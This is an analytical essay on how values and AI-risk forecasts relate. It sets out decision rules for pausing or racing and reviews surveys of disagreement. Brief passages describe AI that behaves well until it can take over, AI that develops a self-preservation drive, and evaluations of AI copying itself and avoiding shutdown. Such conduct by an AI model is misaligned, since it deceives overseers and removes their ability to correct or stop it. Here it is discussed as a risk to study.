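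For forecasts about AI, Jeffrey's reply seems right. A credence is a degree of belief, not a verdict that the evidence has passed some threshold, so values have no threshold to move. High stakes are a good reason to test a model for another month, but not to raise the probability of catastrophe in advance, since the tests could raise or lower it. Someone who reports 40% instead of 20% because extinction would be terrible is treating its badness as evidence that it will happen, and will count that badness again when deciding what to do.

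Rudner's argument is stronger when applied to people who advise governments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to object to Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for science advisers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. If a minister wants a yes or no on whether a model is safe, as some may, the adviser has to choose a threshold, and the minister can ask what it was.

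### What is left of the link

Moral views should therefore correlate with answers that contain words such as "safe", "acceptable" or "catastrophe". They should correlate much less with estimates of the probability that fewer than a thousand humans will be alive in 2100. If Mei's and Jonas's estimates differed by 25 percentage points, their values would not justify the gap.

Values can still influence forecasts indirectly, by affecting what people study. Someone who thinks extinction would prevent trillions of future lives has more reason to spend years reading about it, and may find evidence that others have missed. This can justify a correlation between values and forecasts, but only to the extent that the evidence supports those forecasts. The correlation should shrink once people with different values have read the same evidence.

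A person can favour speed because they think the risk is tiny, or because they care mainly about people alive now and would accept a large risk for their sake. Among supporters of speed, those who give extinction a 30% chance should therefore hold this moral view more often than those who give it a 1% chance, who don't need it to justify speed.

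## What does a given probability of catastrophe imply for pausing, racing or deploying in steps?

Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe could reasonably want to pause it, build it faster or release it in careful steps. To choose, they have to estimate how much each policy would change the 20%. Let p₀ be the risk if development continues at its present pace, pD the risk with a delay, L the loss from a catastrophe, and c the cost of the delay in the same units as L. The expected loss is p₀L without the delay and pD × L + c with it, so delay is better when

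(p₀ − pD) × L > c.

Here are three people's estimates for the same delay.

| | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Felix | 20% | 22% | −2 points |
| Ruth | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Priya and Felix assign the same probability to catastrophe, but Priya has a reason to support the delay and Felix would oppose it even if it had no other drawbacks. His opposition isn't careless, since he might expect a compute overhang to build up or less careful developers to take the lead. Ruth's probability of catastrophe is only a quarter of Priya's, yet she and Priya should agree about the delay unless its other drawbacks amount to between 4% and 5% of L.

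The 20% limits how much a delay can help, since no delay can remove more risk than there is. If the losses from a delay equal 1% of L, anyone who puts p₀ below 1% should oppose it, however well it would work. But a high p₀ is not enough to justify a delay. Someone who puts p₀ at 95% but thinks five more years of research would achieve nothing would gain very little from a five-year pause, though they would gain a great deal from a permanent ban.

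Some correlation between the probability people assign to catastrophe and their support for a pause is still warranted. If everyone expected a pause to remove a quarter of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect a pause to lower it by five percentage points, while someone who puts it at 4% would expect a reduction of one point. The correlation weakens as people disagree more about what fraction of the risk a pause would remove.

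Both p₀ and pD should include catastrophes unrelated to AI. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to risks such as synthetic biology. If a ten-year delay cuts the risk from AI by five percentage points but other dangers add 0.3 points a year, the total risk falls by only two points. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

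Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on values as well as forecasts. About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that only people alive today count. A one-year delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If extinction is a hundred times worse because it also prevents later generations from existing, a reduction of less than 0.01 percentage points is enough.

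### What each policy assumes

The effect of a pause on risk depends on whether it holds. Suppose a pause that holds would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, while one that collapses would raise it by five because the work moves somewhere less careful. The pause then lowers the expected risk only if its chance of holding is above one in three. Someone who, like Priya, puts that chance at two-thirds expects a reduction of five points, while someone who, like Felix, puts it at 20% expects a rise of two. They could agree about everything in AI except whether governments can enforce a pause.

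Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. AI projects might go underground, or move from companies to the military under a national security exemption. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later.

He also describes a trade-off between how easy a pause is to arrange and how long it can last. A leading company can stop without anyone's permission, but only until a competitor catches up, and current leads are a few months at most. A government can impose a longer halt at home while other countries continue. An international ban would cover those countries too, but it would need inspectors, and it might become permanent because nobody would still be developing the technology.

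If a pause gives alignment researchers nothing useful to do, it mostly postpones the same risk. To get her five points, Priya therefore has to believe both that a pause would hold and that the research would work.

Racing depends on a different comparison. Let Δw be the increase in one's chance of finishing first, Δr the amount by which a rival's AI would be more dangerous than one's own, and h the danger that racing adds to whichever AI wins. Racing reduces the risk only when

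Δw × Δr > h.

For example, suppose racing raises a country's chance of winning from 60% to 90%, and its own AI would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for its rival's. Racing is then safer only if the haste adds less than 4.5 percentage points to the overall risk. If racing would raise the chance of winning only from 85% to 90%, the limit falls to 0.75 points.

The case for racing is strongest for people who think alignment is fairly easy. Who builds an AI matters a great deal if it will obey its makers, but if nobody can make it obey, a dictator's superintelligence is about as dangerous as a democracy's, and Δr is close to zero. Suppose a rival's AI would be 30 percentage points more dangerous than one's own if both were obedient, and equally dangerous if neither were. Someone who gives misalignment a 20% chance should then put Δr at 24 points, and someone who gives it an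 80% chance should put it at six. Yudkowsky and Soares think misalignment is almost certain, and they want a global ban on advanced AI and the computing infrastructure behind it. An optimist about alignment who favours racing and a pessimist who opposes it may therefore agree about how bad a dictatorship would be.

Deployment in steps works only if people can see and correct errors before the next step, and if tests can distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk of catastrophe. Leaving aside the improvements between tests, a system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row, compared with 51% for a system with a 20% risk and 73% for one with a 10% risk. Such tests would stop a very dangerous system but would barely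 distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% one. They would also fail to detect an AI that behaves well until it can take over.

Someone also has to act on the results. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has suggested giving competitors a week or two to review each new model, since they understand the technology and have an incentive to keep one another honest. Such reviews might help find problems, but a competitor's objection would stop a release only if the developer or a government had agreed to act on it.

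### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI for another year is worthwhile.

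As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their yearly consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start, because the expected loss is already 12%.

When they should stop depends on how much extra income benefits people who are already rich. If each doubling of income adds as much well-being as the one before, they should continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a total risk of about one in three. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%.

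Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting for each of three prizes.

| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
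| About as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 20% risk is acceptable in five of the nine cells. Someone in the middle row should refuse it even for unlimited wealth but accept it for faster growth and a life twice as long. In that row the benefit of wealth is capped, whereas extra years of life are directly comparable with the years extinction would take away. The rows differ mostly in how people value money, while the last column depends on a forecast about medicine.

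Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For the case of unlimited consumption, Jones reduced the discount rate, which makes later people count for more. In the middle row, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI did nothing for health, because extinction became a greater loss. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because lower death rates make every later generation larger. At the reduced discount rate, this multiplies the total value of the future by about eleven.

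The 91% deserves little weight because it depends on choosing a discount rate that makes the value of the future with AI barely finite. Jones also gives a simpler example, with no discounting and a steady number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan would justify accepting up to a 50% risk of extinction. Many people would reject that too. As he acknowledges, his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but most people think it is worse.

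These models compare using AI with never using it, so they apply better to a permanent ban than to a pause. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk, and only then to compare the remaining risk with his limits. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. The original code had an error, and after a correction in August 2025, the best choice in some cases was a pause.

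### How long is it worth waiting?

To find the best launch date, Bostrom again counts only people alive now. He gives them a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which falls to one in 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence. Safety research meanwhile removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to waiting until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

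where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch, and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. The top of the fraction is the extra share of people who die during a year of waiting. The table applies the formula to several rates of progress.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk is now 20% | Best wait if it is now 80% |
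|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

Whether a given risk is worth taking depends on how fast it is falling. A 15% risk is worth taking if it is falling by a tenth each year, but not if it is halving each year, because a short wait would then remove most of it. Someone who starts at 20% should wait longest when the risk is falling fairly quickly. If it is falling very slowly, waiting gains them too little, and if it is falling very fast, they don't have to wait long.

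Preferences alone can greatly change how long to wait before launching superintelligence. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is eight months. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life today, they should launch at once. If they are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives as well, they should wait 1.1 years. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the same 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

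Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to other work. If they count fully, it makes sense to wait as long as safety research lowers the risk from AI faster than other existential dangers accumulate. The short waits in his analysis are therefore no argument against a long pause for the sake of people not yet born. They do show that someone who cares only about people alive now can still have good reason to wait for years.

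His advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause depends on when safety research is most productive. Once developers have the real system but haven't deployed it widely, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then much slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause before wide deployment for a few months to a few years. He would keep the pause fairly short, partly because systems close to AGI might spread bioweapons or provoke a war before new medicines had passed their trials.

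Bostrom says that this analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In practice, the plan works only if developers who have spent years hurrying stop at the right moment. If takeoff is fast and the leading company is three months ahead, developers may not recognize that moment or may be afraid to stop. Someone who doubts that a late pause will happen has a reason to prefer an earlier one, even if each month of it is less useful.

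### Where the current positions differ

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. They didn't endorse a halt. Huamani reports that Altman expects progress to remain rapid but thinks it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that he considers the slowdown worth its downsides. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction of Amodei's plan and has proposed a standards body, probably funded by industry, to test frontier models.

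In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI means accepting a "fixed, random probability of disaster", since the risk depends on how people build it, which is also the main point of the decision rule. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He says he doesn't want to race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but wants Anthropic to set an example that other companies feel pressure to follow. He admits this works best for the company in the lead, though staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

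His most concrete proposal is that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland used his group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days |
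| 14-day wait for each model, throughout takeoff | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months |

The six-week figure is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. If a full year's delay would lower the risk by five percentage points and shorter delays would lower it proportionally, the 14-day wait would lower it by about 0.4 points and the longer one by about 1.5 to 2. Those reductions are worthwhile if the delays have few drawbacks. But someone who thinks alignment needs many more years of work should expect most of the risk to remain.

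The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's original plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when "You need to stop the car!" In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days per generation of Claude. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, as he supposes, the waits would total only 84 days. His comparison is fair if nobody knows where the danger begins and stopping is possible. Amodei disputes that stopping is possible, because he expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI.

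Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, and try to slow China down as well. Evidence about China's intentions could therefore change his preferred policy from a pause to a reluctant race, even if his view of the technology stayed the same.

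Public campaigns tend to argue from the size of the danger. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Such warnings are evidence about p₀, but they don't show how much a given law would lower it. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a petition for Senator Sanders's bill, partly addresses this by asking for harsh penalties, a new federal agency to police the risk, and a worldwide ban so that nobody builds superintelligence elsewhere.

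Critics of a coordinated slowdown don't have to think the risk is small. Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said in September that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm, Huamani reports. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces made new laws unnecessary. If they are right, an agreement to slow down would have drawbacks and barely change the risk, so p₀ and pD would be nearly equal.

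This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents, where customers leave and victims sue. It is weak for extinction, after which nobody could sue, and for any disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A company bears much of the cost of its own delay but only a tiny part of L. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also been heading for stock market flotations that could break records, though OpenAI has put its own off until at least next year. A company and a government can accept the same probabilities and still disagree about a delay. Suppose a delay would cost a company $100 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the company counts only the $1 trillion it stands to lose in the catastrophe, it should refuse, because the reduction in risk is worth $10 billion to it. A government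 that puts the loss to everyone at $1,000 trillion should insist on the delay, because the same reduction is then worth $10 trillion.

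## How much of the observed clustering do the links account for?

Ada gives "AGI is simple" an 80% chance and Omar gives it 20%, but they agree about what would follow if it's true and if it's false. This one disagreement justifies a gap of 30 percentage points between them on short timelines and 15 on a fast takeoff. To see whether it also justifies gaps on other beliefs, suppose they agree that alignment has a 45% chance of being hard if AGI is simple and a 40% chance if it isn't, and that institutions have a 50% chance of being too weak to cope in either case.

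| | If AGI is simple | If it is not | Ada | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is simple | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Short timelines | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Fast takeoff | 50% | 25% | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Hard alignment | 45% | 40% | 44% | 41% | 3 points |
| Weak institutions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |

Each gap is 60% of the difference between the first two columns. If a survey found people like Ada and Omar 30 points apart on each of the last four beliefs, simplicity would account for the whole gap on timelines, half of it on takeoff, a tenth of it on alignment and none of it on institutions.

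These inputs are illustrative, and other people would choose different ones. If alignment had a 70% chance of being hard when AGI is simple, the gap on alignment would be 18 points. But if simple AGI would resemble today's language models, and these are easier to align than a new kind of AI, the chance that alignment is hard might be 35% if AGI is simple and 45% if it isn't. Ada should then be six points less worried about alignment than Omar. If simple AGI left institutions too little time and raised their chance of failure from 50% to 70%, the gap on institutions would be 12 points.

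Inputs that produce large gaps on all four questions are much harder to find. For Ada and Omar to be 50 points apart on each, simplicity would have to raise the probability of every pessimistic answer by 83 points, for example from 10% to 93%.

The links also limit how much Ada and Omar can disagree about the outcome. If a catastrophe requires all four pessimistic answers to be true, and only simplicity connects them, Ada should give catastrophe a 7.5% chance and Omar 3%. Stronger links would widen this gap, but as long as the two agree about what follows from simplicity, Ada's probability can't be more than four times Omar's, because 80% is four times 20%.

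### A factor of 208

Some people disagree by far more than that. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast and argued for a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the concerned group.

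Neither group's estimates changed much. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. In a larger tournament the year before, specialists and superforecasters had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

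The difference between 20% and 0.12% is easiest to analyse in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. 20% is odds of 0.25 and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the two groups differ by a factor of about 208. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, so five independent cruxes could produce this difference only if they all shifted the odds in the same direction, by an average factor of about 2.9.

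Selection could produce this result even if pessimistic answers didn't cluster. Suppose 1,024 people answer five yes-or-no cruxes by flipping coins, and each pessimistic answer multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 2.9.

| Pessimistic answers | Number of people | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.12% |
| One | 160 | 0.35% |
| Two | 320 | 1.0% |
| Three | 320 | 2.9% |
| Four | 160 | 7.9% |
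| Five | 32 | 20% |

The five answers are uncorrelated in this population. Yet a researcher who recruited 11 people from the top row and 11 from the bottom would find that the two groups disagreed on all five questions. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. That is a sensible way to find out why people disagree, but it can't show how often pessimistic answers go together.

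The study is more useful for showing where the groups disagreed. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (the sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. If four independent disagreements of this kind explained the whole difference, each would have to contribute a factor of about 3.8.

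The two groups agreed much more about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and the loss of half the population. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these happening at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, a difference of a factor of about 1.6 in odds. Much of the factor of 208 therefore depends on the deadline and on what counts as a catastrophe.

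Some of the remaining disagreement came from beliefs that affect several answers at once. Many sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that humans have caused among less intelligent species. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This difference can legitimately produce correlated beliefs, because someone who comes to trust such arguments more should take several AI risks more seriously, even if the risks have nothing else in common. Suppose five claims each have a 70% chance of being true if such arguments are a good guide and a 20% chance if they aren't. Two people who differ by 60 percentage points on whether the arguments are a good guide should then differ by 30 points on each claim.

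The two groups were mostly waiting for different evidence, however, which we might not expect if trust in theory were the main difference between them. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

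Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely be responding to the new evidence that a peer's change of mind suggests than to social pressure. If so, the link is warranted in the same way as trust in a good forecaster, but it can also keep a group in agreement while everyone waits for someone else to change their mind first.

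### How much does expected speed explain?

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), directly estimates one of the links. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which is about 5.4 times the odds.

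Suppose two people accept both figures, but one gives the rapid scenario 80% and the slow one 20%, while the other reverses these. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe should be 8.4% and 3.6%, which differ by a factor of about 2.5 in odds. Even if each were certain of a different scenario, their odds would differ by a factor of only 5.4, and something else would have to account for the remaining factor of about 38 to reach 208.

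The comparison is rough, partly because the panel defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which is much less extreme than extinction or permanent collapse. The 2% and 10% are also medians, and some experts must link speed and risk much more strongly than others. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed that many people. So expected speed can explain part of a large disagreement about risk, as Cotra suspected, but people who agree about speed can still disagree widely about risk.

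### Two viewpoints, weakly held together

Surveys that don't recruit people for their opposing views find milder clustering. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements, and found two viewpoints. The first is that AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that its catastrophic risks are overstated. The second is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

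However, these are clusters of statements, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Since 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The statement closest to a timeline was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Answers to it correlated with answers to seven of the other eight statements, at strengths between 0.22 and 0.33. The eighth, on whether some AIs might deserve moral concern, had a correlation of almost exactly zero. A correlation of 0.33 means one answer accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because answers on a five-point scale are imprecise.

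Legitimate links could easily produce correlations of this size. Someone who thinks AGI is far away has a good reason to think people overstate its risks, and "worth worrying about" already includes a judgement about risk. Field also found that people who knew more AI safety vocabulary tended to be more concerned. Reading the same arguments may have changed several of their beliefs at once, though people who were already worried may have read more. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Field asked for agreement instead of probabilities, so the survey can't show how many percentage points of difference on one belief go with a one-point difference on another.

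Heninger found even less clustering when he spot-checked AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. He compared three pairs of answers:

- when human-level AI would arrive, and whether technological progress would be ten times as fast two years later;
- the chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and the chance of vastly smarter AI within two years of it;
- the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the chance of extinction because people lose control of it.

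None of the pairs looked correlated. This counts against a general factor of doom among these researchers, but it is also less correlation than good reasoning might produce. Two of the pairs compare timelines with takeoff speed, and Kokotajlo thought people's views on these should be heavily correlated. They may not have looked correlated because the opposing effects that Davidson found partly cancel out, or because, as Heninger suggested, the respondents didn't have even a simple model of the subject. Heninger reported no correlation coefficients, and the survey didn't sample the AI safety researchers he was most interested in.

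The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, comes closer to that group. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for AI that could automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033. People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

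The slope is more informative than the correlation. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, so their standard deviation was nearly four years if they were roughly normally distributed. The standard deviation for risk was 24 points. Each year earlier therefore went with about 1.6 points more risk. Losing the years from 2028 to 2040 seemed to justify about 10 extra points, or 0.8 a year, and losing two especially productive years seemed to justify five, or 2.5 a year. The observed slope falls between these rates, so the safety leaders don't seem to link timelines to catastrophe too strongly on average.

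But selection could hide a stronger link. One reader of the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. If people attend only when they expect AGI soon or think it very dangerous, then most attendees who expect it late will think it very dangerous. That would weaken the correlation among attendees even if it were strong among everyone else. Another reader thought the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

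### Pessimism about other dangers

Correlations between less related risks are better evidence of a general factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from biological and nuclear weapons, even though whether AGI is simple has no obvious bearing on the chance of nuclear war.

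Some of this correlation may still be warranted. If killing every human is very difficult, extinction is less likely from AI, a pandemic or a war, and competent governments would reduce all three risks. AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. But some of the correlation may come from differences in how people use small numbers. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds of extinction instead of percentages, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the estimates were about a million times lower. If some people habitually write 0.01% for an unlikely disaster and others write 5%, their estimates for different disasters will be correlated. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament hadn't tested either group for it.

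*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison for the general public. It sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their attitudes to AI. The group least concerned about AI, 11% of the sample, also considered driving problems in their communities less severe than the other groups did. Beliefs about takeoff speed and the fragility of values can't explain that, so the pattern seems to reflect a general tendency to worry or to choose stronger answers in surveys.

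But even the public doesn't fit on a single scale from calm to alarmed. The survey's "Moderate Skeptics" were only moderately concerned about AI but distrusted it strongly, and they were more sceptical of AI driving than the "Extreme Alarm" group. Concern about traffic is also very different from a considered forecast. The result makes a general factor plausible among people who haven't thought much about AI, but it provides little evidence about specialists with detailed arguments.

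### Korzekwa's list and Gao's defence

Korzekwa's comment on Heninger's essay suggests where to look for a general factor among specialists. It lists four beliefs that expecting AGI with little warning doesn't seem to explain: that warning shots will not improve anyone's behaviour, that narrow AI (which does only particular tasks) hardly matters, that computing power will keep getting cheaper in line with past trends, and that someone will almost certainly put great resources into building AGI, even if others try hard to prevent it. Kokotajlo agreed that these should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff, and suggested measuring the actual correlations to see how much a general doom bias affects people.

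"Mildly" seems right for the list as a whole, but some of the links are stronger than others. Expecting cheaper computing power is a reason to expect AGI sooner, and so is believing that nobody can prevent it. But if someone expects AGI soon because they think it is simple, their forecast depends less on cheap chips. Narrow AI also has less time to matter if AGI is two years away, but Korzekwa's impression was that people dismiss narrow AI for a different reason: they think only a superintelligence could steer the world very much.

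The belief about warning shots has the weakest link. A fast takeoff could leave too little time for an adequate response, but that doesn't imply there would be no response, and politicians did respond after the break-in at Hugging Face. If people with short timelines were much more likely than others to think warning shots change nothing, that would be the strongest evidence for a general factor on this list.

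Leo Gao, commenting as leogao, defended the clustering, arguing that many of the questions are about one underlying model. He added that if a community is very good at finding the truth, its members should come to agree on most questions, leaving only a few cruxes. That could explain why people within one camp agree, but not why two camps would settle on opposite answers, since at least one of them must then be wrong about a great deal.

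Gao's point about a shared model is stronger, and Koçak and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They used language models to compare the arguments of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. The comparison identified seven disagreements. Four of these would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy could settle a fifth, which is whether AI will become capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. A survey that asked about each of these five separately would count one underlying disagreement five times.

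This case supports Gao more than most do. When language models found disagreements between a pair of opposing arguments about existential risk, they found 2.6 on average, of which 1.7 were independent of the others. So about a third of the disagreements followed from another one. These figures depend on the models' judgements about what podcast guests said, and the guests might see further connections if they talked to each other. But the figures suggest that a shared model explains a substantial minority of the disagreements, and that most would remain even if people settled the ones that others depend on.

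### Changing one belief

Anyone can test how their own beliefs are linked by imagining a change in one and asking which others would have to change. It helps to write down a probability for each belief first, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an answer was always tentative. The imagined change also needs a specific reason, because different reasons for the same change affect different beliefs.

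Suppose someone expects AGI in 2028, a fast takeoff, a failure to align it and no useful action by Congress. They then imagine METR discovering a serious mistake in its estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which moves their date to 2035. A fast takeoff should seem less likely, because they have lost evidence of a feedback loop. With seven more years, researchers should seem more likely to solve alignment, and Congress more likely to have enough time to act. But they have learned nothing about whether members of Congress want to regulate AI, or whether human values are fragile.

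If the date instead moves to 2035 because a war destroys most of the world's chip factories, researchers and Congress gain the same seven years. But the war doesn't change METR's evidence about the feedback loop, so this person has much less reason to expect a slower takeoff.

If they feel better about everything in both cases, even the motives of Congress, their answers probably reflect a mood. If none of their beliefs change, they may have strong separate reasons for each one, or they may never have connected them. When a belief does change, they should be able to say which link changed it and roughly by how much.

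*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) developed a more formal way to work out such connections. The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced simplified networks of forecasting questions in which the answer to one changes the probabilities of others. The interviews produced 75 questions. A reader with five beliefs can work out the connections on a sheet of paper, but has to consider 20 possible effects, because each belief could affect any of the other four.

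The test works equally well on optimists. Someone who expects AI to stay controllable because it will improve gradually could imagine it going from human level to far beyond in three months. If they would still be just as confident that it would stay controllable, gradual progress wasn't the reason for their confidence.
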